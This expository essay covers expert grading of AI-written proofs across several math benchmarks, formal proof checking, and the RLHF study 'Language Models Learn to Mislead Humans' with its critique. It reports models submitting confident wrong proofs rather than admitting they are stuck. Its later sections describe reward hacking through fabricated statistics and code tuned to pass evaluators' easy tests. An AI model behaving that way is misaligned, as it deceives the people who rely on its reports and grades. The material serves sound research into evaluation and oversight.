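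A scale of four marks leaves more room for dispute, as one of the benchmark's problems shows. The task was to find a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind. GPT-5 found one and got 3 points. Grok 4 submitted a brief sketch with an expression that still contained a long sum, and got 2. Another mathematician might have given Grok 4 full marks for a usable expression, or only 1 point because the problem required a closed formula.

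Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the second grader sometimes didn't know that a result cited by the model exists and applies, and so marked a good solution as incorrect. They expect this to happen much less in the actual grading, because problem authors know the literature around their own problems. That is plausible, but each published grade still depends on one person's knowledge. The two graders could settle this kind of disagreement by looking up the theorem, since it is about a fact rather than taste.

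The researchers also think that classifying an error takes more subjective judgment than deciding whether a solution succeeds. If a model applies a theorem where it doesn't hold, the error could count as incorrect logic, a conceptual error or a hallucinated fact. Mathematicians can write down their own conventions on the grading website, which gives a sample note that classifies matrix errors as calculation mistakes and errors of theory as faulty logic. Two graders with different conventions can find the same mistake but answer two of the eight questions differently.

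Graders may also differ on how much a proof can leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that give opposite verdicts on the same gap. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, a missing argument is a substantial fault unless a competent reader could readily supply it. Under the policy for expert-level proofs, the same gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has no verified reason to think the route fails. IMProofBench defines incorrect logic as "flawed logical steps or invalid reasoning", which leaves unclear whether a gap counts. One grader may therefore mark the logic as incorrect while another does not, even if they agree about what is missing.

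The reliability check did not include human-written proofs, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is specific to AI-written ones. Mathematicians might disagree just as often about the logic of a colleague's draft.

### Models that don't admit they are stuck

In the 2026 update, GPT-5.4 did best, with complete solutions to 49% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had 32%. These figures are estimates because mathematicians had not graded every model on every problem, and a statistical model filled in the missing grades. The uncertainty is about seven percentage points, so the order of the first two could easily be reversed. Newer models are probably well ahead of all four.

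Many problems also have follow-up questions with a single checkable answer, such as the number of graphs for a particular case. On the 40 problems with both kinds of grade, scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.51 with the mathematicians' progress scores. The experts' grades are therefore only moderately related to an independent check of correctness. Some of the mismatch is expected, since a model can compute the right number without being able to prove the general result.

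Schmitt and colleagues report that models almost always attempted a definite answer, even to the open problems, and tended to give a convincing but incorrect proof rather than report being stuck. The mistakes were hard to see. A typical bad proof contained a single false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier, sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". The researchers found no evidence that models detected these errors and presented the proofs anyway, but the researchers often couldn't see the reasoning traces.

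Different models sometimes independently produced proofs with the same false shortcut, so someone who got matching proofs from two models might wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

### Polished submissions to First Proof

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) released ten questions that had come up in the research of its 11 authors. The mathematicians kept the answers, which nobody had published, encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions. They did not formally grade the submissions, but they published their own solutions with comments on each question.

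OpenAI's entry shows how hard it was to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company posted ten attempts by an internal model and at first believed the proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Less than a week later, after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis, it concluded that the proof was wrong, though it still thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct. For some problems, people at the company had chosen the best of several attempts. That helps if they can recognize a correct proof, but otherwise it may select the most persuasive wrong one.

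The mathematicians had also tried the questions on public models before releasing them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, use the published comments to classify the resulting errors. For a question by Martin Hairer, the model assumed without proof that two probability measures were equivalent, which is false in three dimensions, and then reasoned correctly from that assumption to the wrong answer. For one by Mohammed Abouzaid, it showed how to smooth a surface near each corner but never checked that the smoothed pieces fit together. For one by Lauren Williams, in some attempts it replaced the objects in the question with simpler ones and solved the simpler problem instead. In each case most of the lines could be right, and a reader who checked them one at a time might miss the flaw in the overall argument.

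Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, on three of the questions. All eight proofs were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim without adequate justification. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, so a check for fake references would not have exposed the main faults. They also searched the proofs for phrases such as "fundamental result" and "clearly", and had an AI judge examine what followed. This caught an unjustified claim in four of the eight. The other four had no such verbal clue and applied a real theorem or a standard formula where it doesn't hold.

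### Thirty referees and a rule about style

For the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as passing.

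Two instructions kept style from deciding the verdict. Referees could not rate a comprehensible and correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. If a proof contained an error or gap, they were to call the revision minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. This test is more definite than asking how serious the error is, though two referees can still apply it differently.

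The first rule made a visible difference. Two systems gave similar proofs for a problem in computability theory. Referees found one so pedantic that its argument was hard to follow, and the other perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution. Both got minor revisions, mainly for missing citations. For a geometry problem by Richard Schwartz, one system adapted parts of an earlier paper of his almost line by line without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this immediately, but the mathematics was sound and the verdict was again minor revisions. Another system cited older papers on the subject but not this one. A reviewer, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking", but that proof also passed.

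Between them, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. The referees often complained that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that don't contain the result. A reader who judges rigor by the amount of detail could easily approve such a proof, since most of it is careful.

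One problem in probability was to determine when a certain inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had only a partial answer themselves, and said the most important part of their proof was noticing a connection with a well-known conjecture. A system called ProofCouncil did not identify the connection, although its main tool was a version of that conjecture. But it proved the inequality for a family of cases that appears to be new. Whether this shows more or less insight than the contributors' proof depends on whether one values a link to existing theory or a new result. The three referees didn't have to settle that question to judge the mathematics correct and novel, and all recommended minor revisions.

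They also unanimously rejected another system's attempt at the same problem. It relied on a false lemma, and the reviews contained an explicit counterexample.

The referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to test AI proof checkers. Its researchers dropped the weakest system, whose proofs were full of errors, which left about 29 proofs. They then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed, of which 13 were flawed and three were correct. The rate of agreement would have been higher if they had kept the weakest system, since referees readily agree to reject very bad proofs. They also seem to have counted a proof as correct only if no referee found an error, so some of the 13 may have needed only small repairs.

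Even the number of problems the best system solved is uncertain. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the system's developers, counts six of ten as correct up to minor revisions, based on the referees' recommendations. First Proof's later announcement implies seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got "six or seven" basically right.

### Separate scores for correctness and writing

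In the third round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of ten correct, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a system called MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none.

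The separate scores show that mathematicians can judge a proof correct but badly written. First Proof (2026) reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Only one of its ten solutions failed on correctness, so at least two must have been correct but, in the referees' view, poorly written. Citations were also weaker than the mathematics, with referees finding them adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

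The negative marks were meant to discourage the confident wrong proofs that Schmitt and colleagues had described. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, an incorrect solution could lose points, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. Suppose a sound proof earns 1 and a bad one −1. A system that thinks its proof has probability *p* of being sound can then expect

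*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points from submitting it, so it should submit only if *p* is above one half. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. We can't tell from this how good its judgment was, because nobody graded the proofs it might have submitted for the problems it skipped. But it spared the referees from reading up to five wrong proofs, which is a real saving when each takes an expert hours to check.

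First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Some of that may reflect easier problems or different grading. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring rules changed. (Nine of its authors had helped to build one of the June systems, which they disclose.)

### Style scores with and without the wrong proofs

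A sound proof can still be long-winded or hard to follow. Caldwell (2026) notes in *ProofJudge* that quality varies widely even among computer-checked proofs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these differences with a benchmark called ProofRank. They gave 13 leading models 382 competition problems and compared the proofs on five measures: conciseness, avoidance of heavy calculation, ease of following the argument, variety of methods, and ability to use a requested method. They don't assume that a higher score is better, except on the last measure. An expert, for example, may prefer a compressed argument that a student couldn't follow.

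ProofRank avoids one source of disagreement about quality by measuring how short a proof is, not whether it is too short. Two mathematicians can agree that a proof is short and still disagree about whether it is too short.

Its measure of conciseness isn't the number of words, because some problems need long proofs. An AI model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the logic, and the researchers calculate

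words in the original proof / words in the shortened proof

The conciseness ratio is a proof's original length divided by its shortened length. A 300-word proof that shrinks to 150 words has a ratio of 2, so it counts as less concise than a 1,000-word proof that shrinks only to 900, which has a ratio of 1.1. Differences of up to 10% count as ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs averaged 3.5, so more than two-thirds of a typical proof was unnecessary. The proofs often restated the goal and repeated the result before giving the final answer.

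ProofRank compares two models on a problem only if both solved it with the right answer and a complete justification. An AI judge decides whether a solution qualifies, and it was right on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions. The researchers added the condition because models that couldn't solve a problem often wrote wrong proofs that looked elegant, which would have raised the scores of weaker models.

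They then removed the condition to see what would happen. The table shows the effect on how easy the arguments are to follow, as an AI judge rated them:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for ease, correct proofs only | Rank for ease, all proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 4th of 13 | 12th |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 2nd | 8th |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 7th | 2nd |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 6th | 1st |

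Among correct proofs, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its rating for how easy its proofs are to follow is about 0.2. Across all proofs, the correlation in the published ratings is −0.77, so the models whose proofs were easiest to follow tended to be the least accurate. This is probably because a wrong proof can skip the difficult part of the problem, and dealing with that part usually makes a proof harder to read.

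Petrov and colleagues used an AI judge, so their result doesn't show that mathematicians would be fooled in the same way. But a mathematician who rated these proofs for clarity without checking them would have the same problem, because many of the wrong proofs really are simpler.

With the condition in place, four of the five measures had correlations with accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4. The fifth, the ability to use a requested method, had a correlation of 0.89, because an attempt counted as successful only if the proof was also correct. Petrov and colleagues conclude that style and correctness are largely separate. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because with only 13 models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Petrov and colleagues also cite Collins and colleagues (2024), who found that the correctness of a model's mathematics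 and how helpful people considered it were correlated but could differ substantially.

Asking for a particular style can also make proofs less accurate. When the researchers strongly urged models to be brief, the models' proofs became much more concise, but accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points. The models began skipping essential steps or asserting them without proof.

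## Mathematics: correct proofs that do not read like expert work

A rater who rewards proofs for reading like expert work will also mark down correct proofs that don't. These false negatives get less attention than the acceptance of convincing but wrong proofs, partly because nobody has to retract anything when a rater dismisses a correct proof.

### A quartic equation where a mirror would do

In 2025, xAI paid the research organization Epoch AI to evaluate its model Grok 4, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. The resulting report, *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, is now mainly a record of how models of that time solved problems. They tended to turn geometry problems into coordinates and calculate the answer, whereas the best human contestants look for a shortcut.

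One example comes from that year's AIME contest. Take the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 and rotate it 60° counterclockwise around the origin. At which point with positive *x* and negative *y* do the old and new curves cross? Grok 4 and the other leading models solved it like this:

1. Apply the rotation formula, which gives the new curve as *x*² + 2√3*xy* + 3*y*² + 2√3*x* − 2*y* − 16 = 0.
2. Replace *y* with *x*² − 4, which gives 3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.
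3. Solve this quartic equation.

A person might notice that the parabola is symmetric, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*. A reflection doesn't move points on the mirror line, so wherever the old parabola meets that line, the new one does too. Setting −√3*x* equal to *x*² − 4 gives

*x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0

and so *x* = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31, with *y* about −2.27.

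The two methods agree because the quartic factors as (*x*² + √3*x* − 4)(3*x*² − √3*x* − 10). The first factor is the quadratic from the reflection. The second gives two more crossings, away from the mirror line, which the short solution leaves out. They weren't required, but the long calculation is just as sound and slightly more thorough.

Epoch AI did not have anyone score the two solutions. Both would get full marks if graded against an answer key, but a mathematician asked whether each showed insight would probably say yes only to the second.

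The difference was larger on a problem about a line through two random points in a regular hexagon. The official solution answers a similar question for triangles, uses that to answer it for rectangles, and extends the result to the hexagon. Grok 4 described the possible lines with four coordinates and evaluated a quadruple integral. Epoch AI called the official solution elegant but thought Grok 4's approach was in some ways more certain to work, because it didn't depend on having a good idea.

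The habit didn't last in every model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that Deep Think solved the same parabola problem more conceptually, using the fact that a rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin. Deep Think worked more like a mathematician on geometry, but it was still unreliable elsewhere. When the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried it on eight problems from his own research, in six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the stated result.

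### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, measured how far AI proofs differ from the human proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid's *Elements*. They had three models prove all 465 propositions. For each proposition, a model saw the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but no human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

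The researchers compared what each proof cited, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = results that both proofs cite / results that at least one of them cites

If Heath's text cites four results and a model cites seven, including three of those four, the similarity is 3/8, or about 0.38. The average similarity was about 0.37 between Opus and Heath, and about 0.68 between two Opus runs. In comparisons that included the other two models, AI proofs were also more similar to each other than to human ones.

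Much of that gap comes from how many citations the models include. Heath's text averages about 4.1 citations per proposition and Opus about 7.7. At those averages, a proof that cited everything Heath's does would still score only 4.1/7.7, or about 0.53. Two Opus runs cite similar numbers of results, so their similarity isn't limited in this way. An AI judge also classified the proofs by their arguments. It found that 68% of the Opus proofs followed Heath's path at a different level of detail, 5% had exactly the same citations, and 27% took a different route.

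The models' citations also differed from those in Heath's text. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect.

The study has only one human text for comparison. Two mathematicians who proved these propositions independently might also score 0.37 with each other. The results show that the AI runs share citation habits, but not that human mathematicians share a different set of habits.

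On Proposition 5.18, the similarity was zero. The proposition says that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof goes back to his definition of equal ratios. By that definition, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* compares with *nb* (greater, equal or less) in the same way as *mc* compares with *nd*. A direct proof can then be very short:

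- If *n* is greater than *m*, subtract *mb* from both *m*(*a* + *b*) and *nb*. This leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*, which by assumption compare in the same way as *mc* and (*n* − *m*)*d*. Adding *md* back to both gives *m*(*c* + *d*) and *nd*.
- Otherwise, *m*(*a* + *b*) is greater than *nb*, and *m*(*c* + *d*) is greater than *nd*.

In his proof, Euclid supposes that, if the proposition fails, *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to some magnitude other than *d*. He assumes that such a magnitude exists. The direct proof doesn't need this assumption, so a grader who scored proofs by their resemblance to Euclid's would give the more rigorous one the lowest possible score.

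The study's AI judge, which could see Heath's proofs, also failed a few correct proofs. It failed 29 of the 1,395 Opus proofs, and two of the researchers reviewed these and overturned three of the verdicts, all on Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. Opus had proved the statements it received, which concerned only square numbers. Heath's text also deals with cubes, so the judge had marked the AI proofs down for a missing case. The other 26 errors were genuine, so comparing proofs with Heath's did far more good than harm here. But the judge was told to presume a proof valid unless it found a specific defect, and a stricter judge might have failed more sound proofs.

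### An alien code and an unexplained formula

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number *p*, as a clock does at 12. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture is that, if *p* is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for doing so could also be used to efficiently solve a vast range of problems that most experts think can't be solved efficiently.

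The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions to the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also found that its citations were often irrelevant and that it relied on earlier work without explaining how that work got around known obstacles. The proof centered on a "completely new bizarre code" (a code represents information with enough redundancy to test it for errors).

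The theorem is proved, although these faults look like grounds for rejection. OpenAI released a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line. In the 2025 olympiad proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's irrelevant citations tended to appear where it was stuck, so a referee who had learned to distrust such citations would have distrusted this paper too.

The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture contains almost no reasoning to rate. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it sends different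 points to different places however far apart they are.

Claude Fable did the work that led to a map for which this fails. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, as a routine calculation confirms. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, *u* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and a similarly short calculation shows that the other two are zero. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but remains open in two.

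The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog, What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but looks like a miracle (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026). For a general map of this degree, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, with far fewer coefficients in the map to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. A rater would see little of how the author found the example, but anyone can confirm that it is correct by doing the arithmetic.

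### What a proof checker guarantees

Few results are this easy to check by hand. For longer proofs, mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems under fixed rules, rejecting the proof if any step does not. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker.

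A proof's style and length don't affect whether it passes Lean's check. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof wrote a Lean proof for an IMO problem on which only 1% of contestants earned full marks. Epoch AI found the proof accurate but uninspiring, because it worked through low-level cases instead of using a more conceptual argument. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). At one line per second, 40 hours a week, a person would need more than two years to read it.

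Readers don't have to read all of those lines, but they must read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, because the checker can't verify that these match what mathematicians meant. In the Unique Games Conjecture, *p* must stay fixed while the number of equations grows. A formal version that let *p* grow too would be a weaker theorem, and Lean would also accept a proof of it. Readers must also check that nobody has added the hard part as an extra axiom.

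In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker. The determinant is calculated from a table of nine derivatives. If they had only typed in nine formulas, Isabelle could have confirmed a determinant of −2 for the wrong table, so they also proved that the entries are the map's actual derivatives. They state that they prove nothing about the two-dimensional case.

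People can draw wrong conclusions even from a correctly stated theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes an AI proof of a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis. The theorem rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data, but it doesn't affect the best-known uses of quantum computers, such as factoring large numbers. A computer science professor nevertheless told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, and later posted a partial correction. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it.

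A certificate also covers only the formal proof. The accompanying paper can still contain mistakes, and so can an AI model's explanation of the proof or the paper.

### Why people still want proofs they can read

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argued in an open letter quoted by Li and colleagues that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". By that argument, it matters whether people can follow a proof even when a checker can settle whether the theorem is true.

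A proof that people understand is also easier to reuse. The reflection used in the parabola problem works for any angle and any curve symmetric about the *y*-axis. For a rotation of 40°, only the mirror line changes, whereas the long method means starting again with a new quartic.

Tao's post similarly explains the Jacobian counterexample through the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so the map sends three different points to the same point. This explanation gives mathematicians an idea to try elsewhere, which the formula alone doesn't. Tao still had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

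Moshkovitz spent most of October working on the Unique Games proof with GPT-6 Astra and with experts including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. In the abstract of her lecture, included in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she promises a "mental map" of the proof and points out ingredients that may be useful elsewhere. She now describes the bizarre code as "Hadamard with a noise test", a variation on a code that specialists already know. Some of its strangeness evidently came from the writing and from readers' unfamiliarity with the code. An expert rating the proof on October 6 would have recorded that strangeness and might have scored the proof quite differently a month later.

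When Moshkovitz wanted the main claims about one component, GPT-6 Astra assembled them from passages scattered through the text. Her experience also suggests that the original paper may not need to be readable if readers can get explanations on demand. But somebody still has to understand the result well enough to notice when an explanation is wrong.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted to its 2027 meeting to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, production quality doesn't count, and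 authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but one of them has to give it and appear on screen.

The rule mostly separates the test of understanding from the test of correctness. The paper must contain the whole proof, and the video may not correct an error or fill a gap. But reviewers can reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That could exclude a correct and important proof because its author is a bad speaker. The organizers may reasonably accept this risk, since they are choosing talks as well as theorems. An author could also rehearse a fluent script written by AI, and reviewers can't question the author during a video.

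STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. If each submission has one, watching them all would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per person if the 99 committee members divided them equally. The committee describes the rules as an experiment, and authors will learn its decisions in February 2027.

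## What happens when models are trained on reasoning that readers approve of

The professors, physicians and referees in these studies rated models that developers had already trained. Developers also collect ratings during training, where a weakness in the ratings affects what the model learns to write. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People evaluate a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these evaluations, and then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The method doesn't require anyone to establish whether an output is correct.

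This leaves room for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the goal it stands for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented citations as an unusually clear example. Raters can't tell invented citations from real ones unless they check them, and developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

### When persuasion pays as well as accuracy

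Suppose a model attempts 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. If readers accept 90% of the right answers (18) and 10% of the 80 wrong ones (8), then 8 of the 26 answers they accept, or 31%, are wrong.

If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that readers accept 30% of them, readers will accept 24 wrong answers along with the same 18 right ones. Of the accepted answers, 57% are then wrong. The model still gets 20 questions right, but its approval rate has risen from 26% to 42%, and a developer who tracks only approval would think it had improved a great deal. If the developer then trained the model again on the accepted answers, most of the training examples would be wrong.

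The same change does less harm when the model is usually right:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong among accepted answers, if 10% of wrong answers convince | If 30% convince |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 31% | 57% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 3% | 8% |

Why would training make wrong answers more convincing instead of making more answers right? If *a* is the model's accuracy and *w* is the share of wrong answers that convince readers, then

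approval = 0.9*a* + *w*(1 − *a*)

Raising accuracy (*a*) by one percentage point adds 0.9 − *w* points of approval, and raising *w* by one point adds 1 − *a*. At the starting values of *a* = 20% and *w* = 10%, both equal 0.8. Readers' approval therefore rewards better arguments for wrong answers as much as it rewards more right answers, and training will tend to produce whichever is easier. If the model is right 80% of the time and *w* is still 10%, another point of accuracy still adds 0.8 points of approval, but another point of *w* adds only 0.2. The pressure to mislead is therefore greatest on questions that the model mostly can't answer.

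### Readers with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to exploit weaknesses in how real readers judge answers, without anyone intending it. Earlier studies had found, for example, that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The models had seven billion parameters each, which was small even then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

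In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the program on them. None of the evaluators in either task knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

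Both tasks had ground truth. Several people working without a time limit provided it for the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One reward model was trained to imitate people's evaluations of this kind of argument, and the other to imitate the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to imitate, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose easy tests because the students mostly wrote simple ones themselves.

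| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

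The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten students still made more mistakes on those programs. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, which made them more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

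On the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and included more evidence, some of it invented. The original model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one example, both models chose the same wrong answer to a question about open-access journals. The original model made general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained model gave a block of quoted statistics about the British and American economies, which the researchers classify as fabricated. An evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

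After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Training for approval made the code less like good writing, although it had made the arguments more like it, and both changes suited the way people checked the output.

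Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs automatically, using a probe for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe had been nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained by its developers to write flawed code, but it did hardly better than chance on the models in this study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that the probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that these models contained no such signal.

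The study measures how people rate claims they have no time to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. To read one in three minutes, an evaluator would need to read about 1,250 words a minute, around five times the usual speed, and then still judge the argument. The result may not apply to an expert with an afternoon and the source at hand, who could read the passage as the people who set the ground truth did. But experts can work under similar limits, as the contracts professors did when they judged each pair in about 45 seconds.

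### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

The study's main weakness was in its code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. They were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could not check whether the argument was true.

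The model in training didn't receive much of each passage either, because the software cut the text off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. When they reran the training, their models gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", to about 98% of the questions.

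In terms of the formula above, the model had almost no way to raise its accuracy, so it could improve only its persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and they used the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

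When they went back to cutting the text but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly changed. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original set-up, where that fall was the sign of reward hacking. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also made some difference.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the original team's reply. They say that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, because physicians who rate a rationale without the patient's record are in much the same position as this reward model. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model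 that had to answer the question. The paper also presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

Chandna and colleagues found that their corrected model was right more often, but they did not repeat the human evaluations, so they don't know how convincing it was when wrong. Suppose its wrong answers gained as much persuasiveness as in the original study, with readers accepting 47% of them before training and 70% after, and suppose readers accepted 90% of right answers both times. The share of accepted answers that were wrong would still fall, from 35% to 23%, because the model would give far fewer wrong answers. Readers would be misled less often, but they would catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

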